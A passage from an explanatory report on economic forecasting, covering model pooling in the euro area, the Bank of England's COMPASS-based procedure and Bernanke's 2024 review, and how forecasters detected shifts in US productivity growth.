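The results are less favourable in the euro area. In a 2023 study, Čapek and colleagues pooled six DSGE models in five different ways and evaluated the forecasts from 1992 to 2018. One method, dynamic model averaging, gives less weight to older results. Another, Bayesian predictive synthesis, resembles a regression of outcomes on the models' forecasts, with coefficients that change over time. The coefficients can be negative and need not add up to one, so the method can correct a model whose forecasts are always too high or too low.

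The table compares the two best single models and four of the combinations with the Smets-Wouters model, for growth, inflation and the interest rate together. An RMSE ratio below 1 or a log score gain above 0 is an improvement.

| Forecast | RMSE ratio, 1 quarter ahead | RMSE ratio, 4 quarters | Log score gain, 1 quarter ahead | Log score gain, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-equation model | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
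| Small model with a drifting inflation target | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Equal weights | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Dynamic model averaging | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Optimal pool | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Bayesian predictive synthesis | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The best single model beat every combination one quarter ahead, but predictive synthesis did best four quarters ahead, mainly because it forecast interest rates well. Čapek and colleagues conclude that no combination method was systematically better across variables and periods. But forecasters can identify the best single model only in hindsight, and one of the two in the table dates from 2010.

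Equal weights did worst of the combinations, in contrast to the American results. Amisano and Geweke had pooled three models of different types that had all proved competitive. One quarter ahead, two of the six euro-area models had RMSEs about 20% and 25% higher than the Smets-Wouters model's, and equal weights gave those two a third of the total weight. Equal weighting therefore depends on choosing good models first. In support of this, Wu and Griffin (2026) report in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that a 2023 study by Francis Diebold and colleagues found that a simple average of a few well-chosen forecasters did at least as well as more complex weighting.

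How well equal weights perform also depends on the forecast horizon. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) combined a survey of professional forecasters with a Bayesian VAR to forecast two measures of US inflation. Equal weights were the worst of three weighting methods for the current quarter and the best one year ahead, probably because the professionals know much more than the model about the current quarter but lose most of that advantage within a year.

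The largest recent gain comes from pooling people's forecasts. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, combined forecasts of euro-area inflation from 16 participants in an ECB survey. Participants often skip rounds, so a simple average can change just because different people answered. They used a form of predictive synthesis that estimates absent forecasters' likely answers from those of the others. Its RMSE was 8% lower than that of equal weights, and its log score was 33 points higher over 57 quarters. Nearly all of the advantage came from the pandemic and the inflation surge, and the method did worse than equal weights for part of the calmer period before that. Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy gave an RMSE 13% higher than equal weights did.

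Pooling can also make a forecast's range too wide. The variance of a pool is the weighted average of the models' variances plus a term for how far apart their central forecasts are. If two models both have a standard deviation of 1 point but centre on 2% and 4% growth, an equal pool has a standard deviation of 1.4. Wu and Griffin explain that a pool is therefore generally too wide when each model's uncertainty is correct. Amisano and Geweke's models were too narrow, with extreme outcomes happening more often than predicted, so the extra width helped.

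Forecasters can correct a pool by comparing its past forecast distributions with what happened. Wu and Griffin did this for a pool of four simple models of US inflation, which had tended to forecast inflation too high. The correction removed most of the bias, but even the best version raised the average density given to actual inflation by only about 3%. A more flexible version with 13 parameters made the log score worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

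### What a pool needs

To estimate weights, a forecaster needs many forecasts whose outcomes are known. When Amisano and Geweke restarted the optimal pool in 2008, they had at most 15 quarters of data for estimating its weights. The pool scored 5.4 points below equal weights and did worse than two of its three member models. Almost all of the euro-area combinations also did badly in their first years.

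The shortage of data is much worse at long horizons, because the official US figures contain only seven complete, non-overlapping decades for scoring forecasts of ten-year growth. With so few results, the weights would mostly reflect the forecaster's prior, especially for models of AI-driven growth, which describe conditions that have not yet occurred. Equal weights don't need to be estimated, but the forecast then depends largely on which models are included.

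For pooling to help, the models must also disagree before the event. A pool can never give an outcome a higher density than its most accurate member does. In 2007, most central banks' DSGE models were variants of the Smets-Wouters model and had no credit market. Pooling ten of them would have produced much the same forecast as using one, and no choice of weights could have added the risk they all left out. The friction model was useful because it gave a different forecast when spreads widened, but a forecaster had to include it while its record still looked slightly worse.

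## How do central banks combine models and judgement in practice?

Central banks combine models and judgement mostly by hand. Staff build a forecast around one main model, adjust it using results from many others, and add their own judgement. At many central banks, policymakers then change it again. Formal pools like those described in the last section serve mainly as a check on the result. The Bank of England has documented its procedure in unusual detail. Its forecasts of growth and inflation have been far more accurate than those of simple models for the current quarter, but about equally accurate two or three years ahead.

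### One forecast round at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members, who set UK interest rates and publish a three-year economic forecast every quarter. Since 2011 the main model behind the forecast has been COMPASS, a DSGE model of an open economy in which wages and prices adjust slowly. *The Bank of England's forecasting platform* (Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues, 2013) describes the model in full.

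The Bank deliberately kept COMPASS small so that staff could understand it and run it quickly. The original version forecast only fifteen variables. It had no banks, no energy sector, no value added tax (VAT) and only one interest rate. The Bank supplements it with a suite of more than 50 other models. Some describe what COMPASS leaves out, such as energy prices. Others extend its forecasts to more variables. For example, COMPASS forecasts total hours worked, and an add-on model with 150 variables converts them into an unemployment rate. The rest provide alternative forecasts, including seven models of business investment and about fifteen purely statistical models.

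Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, watched the November 2023 forecast round while reviewing the Bank of England's forecasting methods. According to his review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a round begins five to six weeks before the policy meeting, when new national accounts come out. Staff update the previous forecast with the new data. They use statistical models and recent news to estimate the current and next quarters, and the longer forecast has to start from those estimates.

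Two or three weeks into the round, the MPC joins the discussions. Its members question the assumptions, ask for more analysis and add judgements of their own. During the inflation surge, for instance, they came to believe that high inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the wage and inflation forecasts. Members approve the final forecast in the week before the decision. Burgess and colleagues report that a round typically draws on at least 40 suite models and several hundred runs of COMPASS.

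The published forecast is also conditional on interest rates following the path that financial markets expect and on the government keeping to its announced policies, even if the MPC expects something else. In February 2021 the Bank therefore had to assume that the government's pandemic furlough scheme would end on schedule, although most people expected an extension. The government extended the scheme shortly afterwards, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast.

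### How a suite result enters the main forecast

If a suite model indicates that a credit squeeze will reduce output, staff look for shocks that make COMPASS produce the lower path for GDP. COMPASS then calculates how those shocks affect the rest of the forecast. If staff just typed in a lower GDP figure, it would no longer fit the figures for spending, inflation and interest rates.

A made-up model with one equation shows the method:

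xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + zₜ

Here x is the percentage difference between output and its previous forecast, and z is a shock. If the suite model puts output 1% below the previous forecast next quarter, 0.8% below it in the second quarter and 0.4% below it in the third, staff can rearrange the equation to find the shocks they need:

zₜ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₁

The answers are −1, −0.3 and 0. The third shock is zero because the model's own dynamics already produce the 0.4% shortfall.

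COMPASS has eighteen kinds of shock, and several of them could lower output by the same amount. A fall in household spending would also reduce inflation, whereas a fall in productivity would raise firms' costs and might increase inflation. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the path of output but predict that inflation will move in opposite directions, because they chose different shocks.

Burgess and colleagues illustrate these choices with the 2008 crisis. Between August and November that year, the Bank's forecast for credit spreads, the gap between what borrowers pay and the Bank's own interest rate, rose sharply. They ran the increase through two suite models, a DSGE model in which banks lend less when their own wealth falls and a VAR that separates changes in the supply of credit from changes in demand. Output fell in both. Inflation fell in the DSGE model but rose in the VAR,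 although the VAR's range of uncertainty included a small fall.

The models disagreed about inflation, so Burgess and colleagues used only the models' estimates of the effect on output. They used the DSGE model to divide this effect between consumption and investment. They then reproduced it in COMPASS with shocks to borrowing costs, investment and productivity, assuming that households and firms anticipated the shocks. At each step they judged how far to trust a particular model, without assigning it a numerical weight.

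Leaving a cause out of a model can also distort its explanation of past data. The UK government cut VAT from 17.5% to 15% in December 2008 and restored it in January 2010. COMPASS did not include VAT, so it attributed much of the resulting swing in inflation to changes in firms' profit margins and monetary policy. Burgess and colleagues estimated the tax effect separately, removed it from the data and ran COMPASS again. The model then attributed less of the swing to margins and monetary policy, and less still once the effect of energy prices was also estimated and removed. These errors affect forecasts too, because different shocks fade at different speeds in COMPASS.

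Staff can also override a model's estimate of how long a shock will last. In another example, new data published between November 2011 and February 2012 showed weaker business investment than before. COMPASS treated the weakness as temporary and predicted a rebound, with quarterly investment growth about half a percentage point higher during the first half of the forecast. But four of the seven investment models had already forecast weaker investment than the MPC, and the euro-area crisis was getting worse. Burgess and colleagues show how staff could make the shock last longer, so that investment stayed low. They add that later data would probably have justified this.

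### Why the Bank does not simply average its models

The Bank of England's model designers knew that averages of many models tend to forecast well. Kapetanios, Labhard and Price (2007) worked on combining the Bank's statistical models in *Forecast combination and the Bank of England's suite of statistical forecasting models*, and staff often take a weighted average of those models' forecasts. Citing this research, Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that DSGE models and their competitors typically forecast GDP and inflation no better than simple one-variable equations.

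Burgess and colleagues accept that formally averaging models might be more accurate, but they chose to organise the Bank of England's forecast around one structural model, COMPASS, because the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has to explain its decisions. A pooled forecast might put inflation at 2.6% with no explanation that the committee could debate or the governor defend in public. When suite models disagree, staff therefore usually try to find out why, and the MPC decides whether to adjust the forecast. Burgess and colleagues also considered the DSGE-VAR, but thought it would be hard to apply to a model as large as COMPASS.

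Bank Underground's *How did the Bank's forecasts perform before, during and after the crisis?* (2015) compared the MPC's forecasts with those of COMPASS and the Bank's suite of statistical models. All the forecasts did badly in the financial crisis, but expert judgement and other information from outside the models could improve the models' forecasts, especially up to a year ahead.

### Other central banks

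Bernanke compared the Bank of England with six other central banks and found that all combine models with substantial judgement. They differ in their main model and in how closely policymakers take part.

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, uses a DSGE model for its main forecast, as New Zealand's central bank does. It has also gone further than most central banks towards formally pooling forecasts. In the late 2000s it introduced a system that averages density forecasts from many statistical models, weighted by past accuracy, to forecast growth and inflation over the next few quarters. The DSGE model supplies the economic account of the years after that. The evidence supports this division, because statistical models can make better use of recent data and short horizons provide enough results to estimate the pool's weights.

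Sweden's Riksbank has long run a DSGE model and a Bayesian VAR side by side. In the 2007 comparison described in the fourth section, its official forecasts beat both models on GDP growth at most horizons but did not beat either on inflation, so judgement seems to have improved the growth forecasts and worsened the inflation forecasts.

The Federal Reserve's main model, FRB/US, is semi-structural, and so is the Bank of Canada's. In such models, theory often supplies the level that a variable should approach in the long run, and past data determine how quickly it gets there. The Bank of England's add-on model for the labour market has a typical equation of this kind. It forecasts participation, the share of people who have or want a job:

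change in participation = change in its trend − 0.31 × (last quarter's participation − trend) + 0.15 × (employment rate − its trend)

If participation is one percentage point below trend and employment is at its trend, about 0.31 points of the gap close in the first quarter and 0.23 points remain after a year. The semi-structural equation takes this speed of adjustment from the data, whereas a DSGE model would have to derive it from households' decisions. Using the data usually improves the fit but leaves the equation more exposed to the Lucas critique.

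The Federal Reserve's staff make their forecast with little or no input from policymakers, who publish their own projections anonymously. The Bank of Canada's staff also give policymakers a complete forecast, and the policymakers then publish one of their own. Both banks therefore have separate records of what the staff and the policymakers expected. At the Bank of England, the staff and the Monetary Policy Committee build a single forecast together, so it is harder to tell whose judgement improved it.

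### What the adjustments have added

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is the best recent test of the Bank's forecasting procedure. It compares the published forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with an autoregression, a Bayesian VAR, COMPASS without judgement, and the average of a survey of outside forecasters. The models used only the data available at each date. The table shows each alternative's RMSE divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means that the Bank was more accurate.

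| Forecast | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: Bayesian VAR | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: COMPASS alone | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation: outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: autoregression | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: Bayesian VAR | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
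| GDP growth: COMPASS alone | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: outside forecasters | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth: autoregression | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth: COMPASS alone | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank's forecasts of current growth and inflation were about three times as accurate as those of the autoregression or COMPASS. As with the professional forecasters in the second section, much of this advantage probably came from more recent information. During the pandemic, staff could follow lockdowns and monthly data that the models did not use. By the second year of the forecast, the advantage had disappeared, and an equation that used only past inflation did as well as the Bank's combination of models, staff and committee.

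A few very large errors dominate this comparison. The Bank's RMSE for inflation two years ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 4.9 in 2022–25. A ratio of 1.0 therefore mainly means that every method missed the inflation surge by a similar amount, and is little evidence of which method is better in ordinary years.

The results for COMPASS probably overstate how well it would have forecast in real time. The Bank re-estimated the model at each date, but it used the latest version, in which staff had improved the treatment of energy after the price rises of 2021 and 2022. That version did not exist in 2021. Tests of the Smets-Wouters model have the same hindsight problem.

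For unemployment in the current quarter, the autoregression's error was less than a third of the Bank's. The Bank attributes its larger error partly to repeated changes in the end date of the furlough scheme, but its errors were also fairly large at other times, and since 2015 it has tended to overpredict unemployment.

### The inflation errors of 2021 to 2023

UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's governing body asked Bernanke for his review in July 2023, after widespread criticism. The next table shows the RMSEs he reports for inflation forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points. He left out the Federal Reserve because the timing of its forecasts makes them hard to compare.

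| Central bank | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |

The Bank of England was in the middle of the group. Private forecasters of UK inflation did no better, with an RMSE of 4.67 points in the last period. Their errors rose and fell almost exactly with the Bank's. Bernanke concludes that global shocks caused most of the errors and that there is little reason to single out the Bank. Any shortcomings in method were common to central banks.

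The ranking is also weak evidence about which kind of main model is best. The Bank of Canada had the smallest errors with a semi-structural model, but Norges Bank came second with a DSGE model. As Bernanke points out, countries faced different shocks. The rise in natural gas prices, for example, hurt Britain and the euro area much more than the United States.

In its later evaluation, the Bank reached a similar view of the peak. It estimates that unexpected energy prices explain about half of the eight-point error and that other global factors explain most of the rest. But these shocks cannot fully explain why the Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022. High inflation probably fed into wages, and there may have been a more lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and wages.

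### Bernanke's criticisms

Bernanke found the most serious problems in the Bank's software and models. Some software was out of date, and staff had to move results between models by hand. Because a new forecast was always due in a few weeks, they had too little time to re-estimate and test the models.

By then COMPASS had lost much of its role. Staff now used a semi-structural model to predict how interest rates or asset prices would affect the economy. COMPASS's forecasts tended to return to normal too quickly, partly because the model assumed that people always expect inflation of 2% in the long run. Bernanke suggests that its main remaining use may have been to combine the other models' results and keep the accounts consistent. The Bank still organised its forecast around a structural model, but the model's theory no longer had much influence on the numbers.

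He also criticised incrementalism, his term for starting each forecast from the last one and making small changes. The Bank usually added new judgements on top of old ones, so a correction could stay in the forecast long after people had stopped asking whether it was needed. If staff have to correct the same equation every quarter, the equation is probably wrong, and the corrections can hide the fault.

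Adjusting forecasts gradually can delay the recognition of a structural change. Suppose wage growth rises permanently from 3% to 6%, and each quarter the forecaster closes a third of the gap between the previous forecast and 6%. The next four forecasts are 4%, 4.7%, 5.1% and 5.4%. Each is more accurate than the last, but all are too low. Bernanke regards a long run of errors in the same direction as a particularly strong sign that forecasters should rethink their model. The Bank's forecasts for wages and inflation after 2022 fit this pattern, although a series of unlucky shocks could also produce it.

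### Models and scenarios

In his twelve recommendations, Bernanke advised the Bank to replace COMPASS or at least overhaul it, but he did not say what kind of model should take its place. The new framework should include detailed accounts of finance, housing and energy, and should allow for wages and prices to push each other up and for long-run inflation expectations to drift. It should also put more emphasis on productivity, labour supply and other influences on what the economy can produce.

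He also wanted the MPC to rely less on a single central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios. A scenario might show the effects of a different path for interest rates, or of one of the committee's main assumptions being wrong. Scenarios can also help explain past errors. Staff could rerun an old forecast with actual energy prices, and any remaining error would have to come from the models, the judgements or other shocks.

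Another proposal was to drop the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of outcomes and their probabilities. The Bank sets the width of each fan mainly from its past errors, and the MPC can tilt it upwards or downwards. Bernanke found that the charts had weak foundations and that the public paid them little attention. But a fan chart is a density forecast, so economists can give it a log score. They cannot score a scenario this way unless the Bank also gives its probability. Replacing fan charts with scenarios could therefore make the Bank's view of risks easier to understand but harder to test.

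### Replies to the review

The Bank of England (2024) responded on the day of publication and promised to act on all twelve recommendations. It admitted that it had struggled to balance models and human judgement during the recent shocks. It also acknowledged that a framework that worked well in calm times might be less robust in an economy transformed by structural change, such as the emergence of artificial intelligence.

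Tax Research UK's *Ben Bernanke's review of the Bank of England was doomed* (2024) argued that Bernanke had not asked the right questions, and that the governor's readiness to accept his proposals was the surest sign that he had "missed his target". Bernanke's terms of reference limited him to forecasting and its use in policy, so the Bank's wider approach to inflation was outside his remit. Economists who follow the Bank closely pointed to narrower omissions, and discussed whether the MPC should publish the interest-rate path it prefers or whether staff should be responsible for the forecast, as they are at the Federal Reserve.

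Michael McMahon, an economist who used to work at the Bank, was more positive. He told MNI that without the review "they would still be in the old world", and he saw a compelling case for replacing the market path for interest rates (*Bernanke Forces BOE Rate Path Verdict*).

A deeper objection, which critics had raised since the financial crisis, is that DSGE models are the wrong tool. Burgess and colleagues replied in 2013 that the crisis had challenged every kind of model, and that a suite of models could supply what the main one lacked. Simple statistical models and private forecasters also missed the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, which supports their first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the suite already contained models that included energy and the Bank still underestimated how long inflation would last.

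### What the Bank has changed

The published forecast used to represent the MPC's "best collective judgement". By early 2026, the staff proposed a central projection, and a majority of members needed only to agree that it was a reasonable baseline. Members who saw the economy differently no longer had to reconcile their views in one set of numbers.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) shows the new approach. It still has a central projection, alongside a section on risks and sensitivities and an annex of simulations for different interest-rate policies. At the February meeting, the committee voted five to four to keep the Bank's interest rate at 3.75%.

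COMPASS remains the central framework for the medium-term forecast, with the better treatment of energy mentioned above. In their policy tools, staff have also adjusted how quickly interest rates affect the economy, and they review productivity and other supply conditions more often. Work on the labour market, the links between wages and prices, and inflation expectations was still to come in January 2026, although these are the areas where Bernanke's criticisms and the Bank's own errors overlap most.

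Outsiders can now check more of the Bank's modelling work. The Bank has started a series of technical papers on its models, described in *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (Bank of England, 2025). One of them, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues' *Learning from forecast errors* (2026), explains the methods behind the evaluation report, and the Bank has also published the data and code. The Bank remains committed to using many models. Bank economists Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek wrote in *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (June 2026) that no single model provides definitive answers.

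### Can anyone score a suite without written weights?

A suite of models can be useful even without explicit weights. In the 2008 example, it showed that two reasonable models gave opposite predictions of whether a credit squeeze would raise or lower inflation, which COMPASS alone could not have revealed. Informal weights also have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions, because a committee can give more weight to a model whose mechanism fits the situation. Formal weights depend on past accuracy, which may be irrelevant to a new kind of shock.

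The disadvantage is that the committee may also ignore the model. If the final forecast omits a risk that appeared in one of the suite models, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee discussed the risk and gave it little weight or never discussed it. They also cannot learn whether the committee usually gives such models too little weight.

The Bank's evaluation only partly solves this problem, because comparing the published forecast with that of COMPASS alone measures the combined effect of the suite, the staff and the MPC. Suppose COMPASS forecasts growth of 2.0%, the suite models lead staff to lower this to 1.6%, and the MPC raises it to 1.9%. If growth turns out to be 1.5%, the published forecast has an error of 0.4 points, only slightly better than COMPASS's 0.5. The comparison doesn't show that the suite had reduced the error to 0.1 before the MPC increased it.

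To separate the two effects, the Bank would need to save the complete forecast at each stage and score every version. Staff already record the judgements that they and the MPC make or change in each round, and Bernanke recommended a system to trace how those judgements contributed to later errors. Four rounds a year would give about 40 comparisons at each horizon over a decade. That might be enough to detect a regular bias in the MPC's changes, but not nearly enough to estimate separate weights for 50 models.

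## How did these methods cope when the economy changed?

These methods coped best when one of the models already had a mechanism for the change. Del Negro and Schorfheide's DSGE-VAR predicted that a stricter interest-rate policy would make inflation steadier, because one of the three equations in its theory describes the central bank's policy. Changes in trend growth were much harder to handle. US forecasters took about five years to recognise the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, and about as long to recognise the acceleration of the 1990s. The UK's official forecasters repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity growth that did not come.

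Most of the evidence on trend growth comes from professional forecasters, because DSGE-VARs and formal pools were new or did not yet exist when the trends changed. But professionals could use any model and any news, so their record is a fair test of theory, data and judgement together.

### A new interest-rate rule

Del Negro and Schorfheide asked what a forecaster with data only through 1979 could have predicted about the Federal Reserve's next policy. Many economists believe that the Fed responded more strongly to inflation under Paul Volcker, who took over that year, and his successor Alan Greenspan than it had under the three chairmen before them. In the model's interest-rate rule, ψ₁ measures this response. If ψ₁ is 1.1, a one-point rise in inflation eventually leads the Fed to raise its interest rate by 1.1 points, so the real interest rate (that rate minus inflation) rises by only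 0.1 points. If ψ₁ is 1.8, the real rate rises by 0.8 points, which discourages spending much more.

They first estimated the DSGE-VAR on the old data. Then they changed ψ₁, kept their estimates of the other parameters, and worked out the artificial data the altered theory implied. They combined the artificial data with the old, real data and used the resulting VAR to simulate many 80-quarter histories. They measured how much growth, inflation and the interest rate varied in each history after the first eight quarters, and compared the results with US data from the third quarter of 1982 onwards.

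Under the stricter rule (ψ₁ = 1.8), the predicted variability of inflation was centred on the actual value, while under the old rule (ψ₁ = 1.1) it was usually too high. For the interest rate, predicted variability was too low under the stricter rule and tended to be too high under the old one. The method failed for output growth, which also became steadier in the US after 1979, because changing ψ₁ hardly affected the prediction. Del Negro and Schorfheide suggest that growth may have become steadier because of a change in technology shocks, which the experiment did not include.

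The calculation still includes the old data to correct the theory's forecasts, because the theory is partly wrong. Del Negro and Schorfheide did not know how the theory's faults depend on policy, so they had to assume that a correction learned under the old policy would still be right under the new one. This assumption is risky. The old data also reflect what people expected of the Fed before 1979, so part of the correction may apply only to the old policy.

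The one-coefficient example from the third section shows the effect. The data gave a coefficient of 0.6, the theory gave 0.2, and a prior weight of λ = 0.6 produced an estimate of 0.45. If a new policy lowers the theory's value to zero, the estimate falls to about 0.38, a drop only three eighths as large as the theory predicts. With λ = 5, the drop would be five sixths as large. In Del Negro and Schorfheide's results, the predicted effects were also larger at higher values of λ.

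At λ = 0 the forecast ignores the new policy. The method fully meets the Lucas critique only at λ = ∞, where the forecaster relies entirely on the theory. But the forecaster then loses the corrections that made the DSGE-VAR more accurate than the theory alone. The weight that gives the best forecasts under an unchanged policy is therefore too low for the forecast to include the full effect of a new one, even if the theory is right about that effect.

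Del Negro and Schorfheide say that the experiment is not a pure out-of-sample test, because they took the value 1.8 from studies of the Volcker and Greenspan years. A forecaster in 1979 would have had to guess how strict Volcker would be. Del Negro and Schorfheide also kept the old value above 1 so that the model would have a unique solution, although some studies put it below 1. The real change in policy may therefore have been larger than the one they tested.

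Trend growth is another of the theory's thirteen parameters, so a forecaster could change it in the same way. But a central bank can announce a new policy, whereas forecasters have to detect a new trend from the data.

### Noticing the acceleration of the 1990s

Trend growth in US productivity (output per hour of work) was about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, 1.5% in the 1970s and nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. These shifts are fairly clear in hindsight. To see how they looked at the time, Edge, Laubach and Williams collected the estimates of long-run growth that forecasters published each January or February (*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, 2004).

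The table shows estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), along with the results of a simple learning rule, which the next part explains. The last two columns give productivity growth in the previous year, first as it appeared at the time and then as it appeared in 2004. All figures are in percent per year.

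| Start of | CBO | CEA | SPF | Learning rule | Previous year's growth, first figure | Previous year's growth, 2004 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
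| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Economists now date the acceleration in productivity to the mid-1990s. By early 1999, however, the CEA and the SPF had raised their estimates of trend growth by only 0.1 percentage points since 1995, and the CBO had raised its estimate by 0.5. All three made large increases in early 2000. Individual experts changed their minds at a similar pace. Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1% in 1997, the average for the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon's estimate rose from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

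Poor data contributed to the delay. In early 1997, the official figures implied that productivity had grown by just 0.7% in 1996, so the acceleration looked like a slowdown. By 2004, the 1996 figure had been revised to 2.5%. Part of the jump in 2000 came from a change in how statisticians measured GDP, which raised measured growth for earlier years. The SPF's forecasters said this change had added about 0.2 percentage points, on average, to their long-run growth estimates.

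The slowdown of the 1970s took just as long to recognise. The CEA estimated trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977. It did not lower its estimate to 1.5% until 1979.

### A simple rule that matches the experts

Edge and colleagues found that one line of arithmetic reproduces the experts' estimates remarkably well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

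If the old estimate of trend growth is 1.5% and productivity grows by 3%, the new estimate is about 1.67%, which is the old estimate plus 0.115 times the difference. This is a simple form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a slowly changing trend from temporary noise. The multiplier, called the gain, depends on how much the trend usually changes compared with the noise. A gain of 0.115 is right if the typical yearly change in the trend is about an eighth the size of the typical temporary disturbance.

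The rule uses only past productivity figures, yet its estimates fell in 1997, recovered in 1998, dipped in 2002 and rose again in 2003, as the SPF's did. Edge and colleagues had based the gain on an earlier study of GDP, although a value of about 0.10 would have matched the survey best. The professionals could also draw on economic theory and their knowledge of computers and the internet, but this does not seem to have helped them recognise the acceleration any sooner than it showed up in the rule's estimates.

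A higher gain would make the rule learn faster. The next table shows how much of a permanent change in trend growth an estimate picks up over time, ignoring noise. It compares a plain average of the last twenty years, the length of history that several of the VAR and DSGE tests in earlier sections used, with two gains that Edge and colleagues tested.

| Method | After 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
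|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 20 years | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Learning rule, gain of 0.115 | 22% | 46% | 71% | 91% |
| Learning rule, gain of 0.219 | 39% | 71% | 92% | 99% |

Faster learning also means reacting more to noise. With a gain of 0.219, the estimate would have dropped to 0.8% in 1997, when the acceleration had already begun, and climbed to 3.2% in 2004. Forecasters have seen too few changes in trend to offer much guidance on the right speed. One study that Edge and colleagues cite could not rule out a gain of zero, which would mean the trend never changes.

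Better data would have helped only a little. When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the revised figures from 2004, the estimate rose more steadily, but by only 0.2 points between 1995 and 2000.

### When people don't know the trend

The delay also affects what a structural model should predict. Edge and colleagues built a model in which households choose how much to work and save, and then permanently raised the growth rate of technology. In one version everybody recognises the change immediately, and in the other people use the learning rule.

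If households and firms recognize faster growth immediately, employment and investment fall sharply in the model. Households expect to be richer later, so they will save only if the return on saving is higher. In the model's long-run equilibrium, one extra percentage point of growth in consumption per person raises the real return by about one percentage point. At that higher return, firms want less capital relative to output, so they cut investment. In the late 1990s, by contrast, US investment and employment boomed.

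The version with learning produces a boom. At first people think that most of the rise in productivity is temporary, so they don't expect much higher incomes or interest rates in the long run. Meanwhile, firms invest and hire more because workers are more productive. Long-term interest rates rise only gradually, as they did in the late 1990s. A structural model with the correct new trend can therefore still forecast the next few years badly if it assumes that people already know the trend.

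Del Negro and Schorfheide suspected a similar problem in their policy experiment. They left out the first two years partly because people in their model understand a new policy immediately, whereas real households and firms may have needed time to believe that Volcker's policy would last.

*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, estimates a business-cycle model in which beliefs about long-run growth can be wrong. The model allows trend growth to change suddenly but does not require it to. The paper notes that economists' views of long-run growth have shifted greatly within short periods, and concludes that the trend changes often, is hard to identify at the time, or both.

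### The slowdown after the mid-2000s

By early 2004, US forecasters had largely accepted the acceleration in productivity. The SPF's estimate of 2.6% was its highest in ten years. Productivity growth then slowed again, and from 2005 to 2019 output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by only about 1.5% a year. Extending the CBO's 2004 estimate of 2.2% over that period would have put output per hour about 11% too high by 2019. Some of the optimistic growth surveys that worsened the Smets-Wouters model's forecasts come from the same period.

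The errors lasted longer in the UK. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the government's official forecasts since 2010. *Forecasting potential output* explains that the OBR forecasts how much the economy can produce by forecasting the supply of labour, the stock of capital and total factor productivity (TFP), the efficiency with which the economy combines labour and capital. Much of the forecast depends on the growth rate of TFP, which is a judgement.

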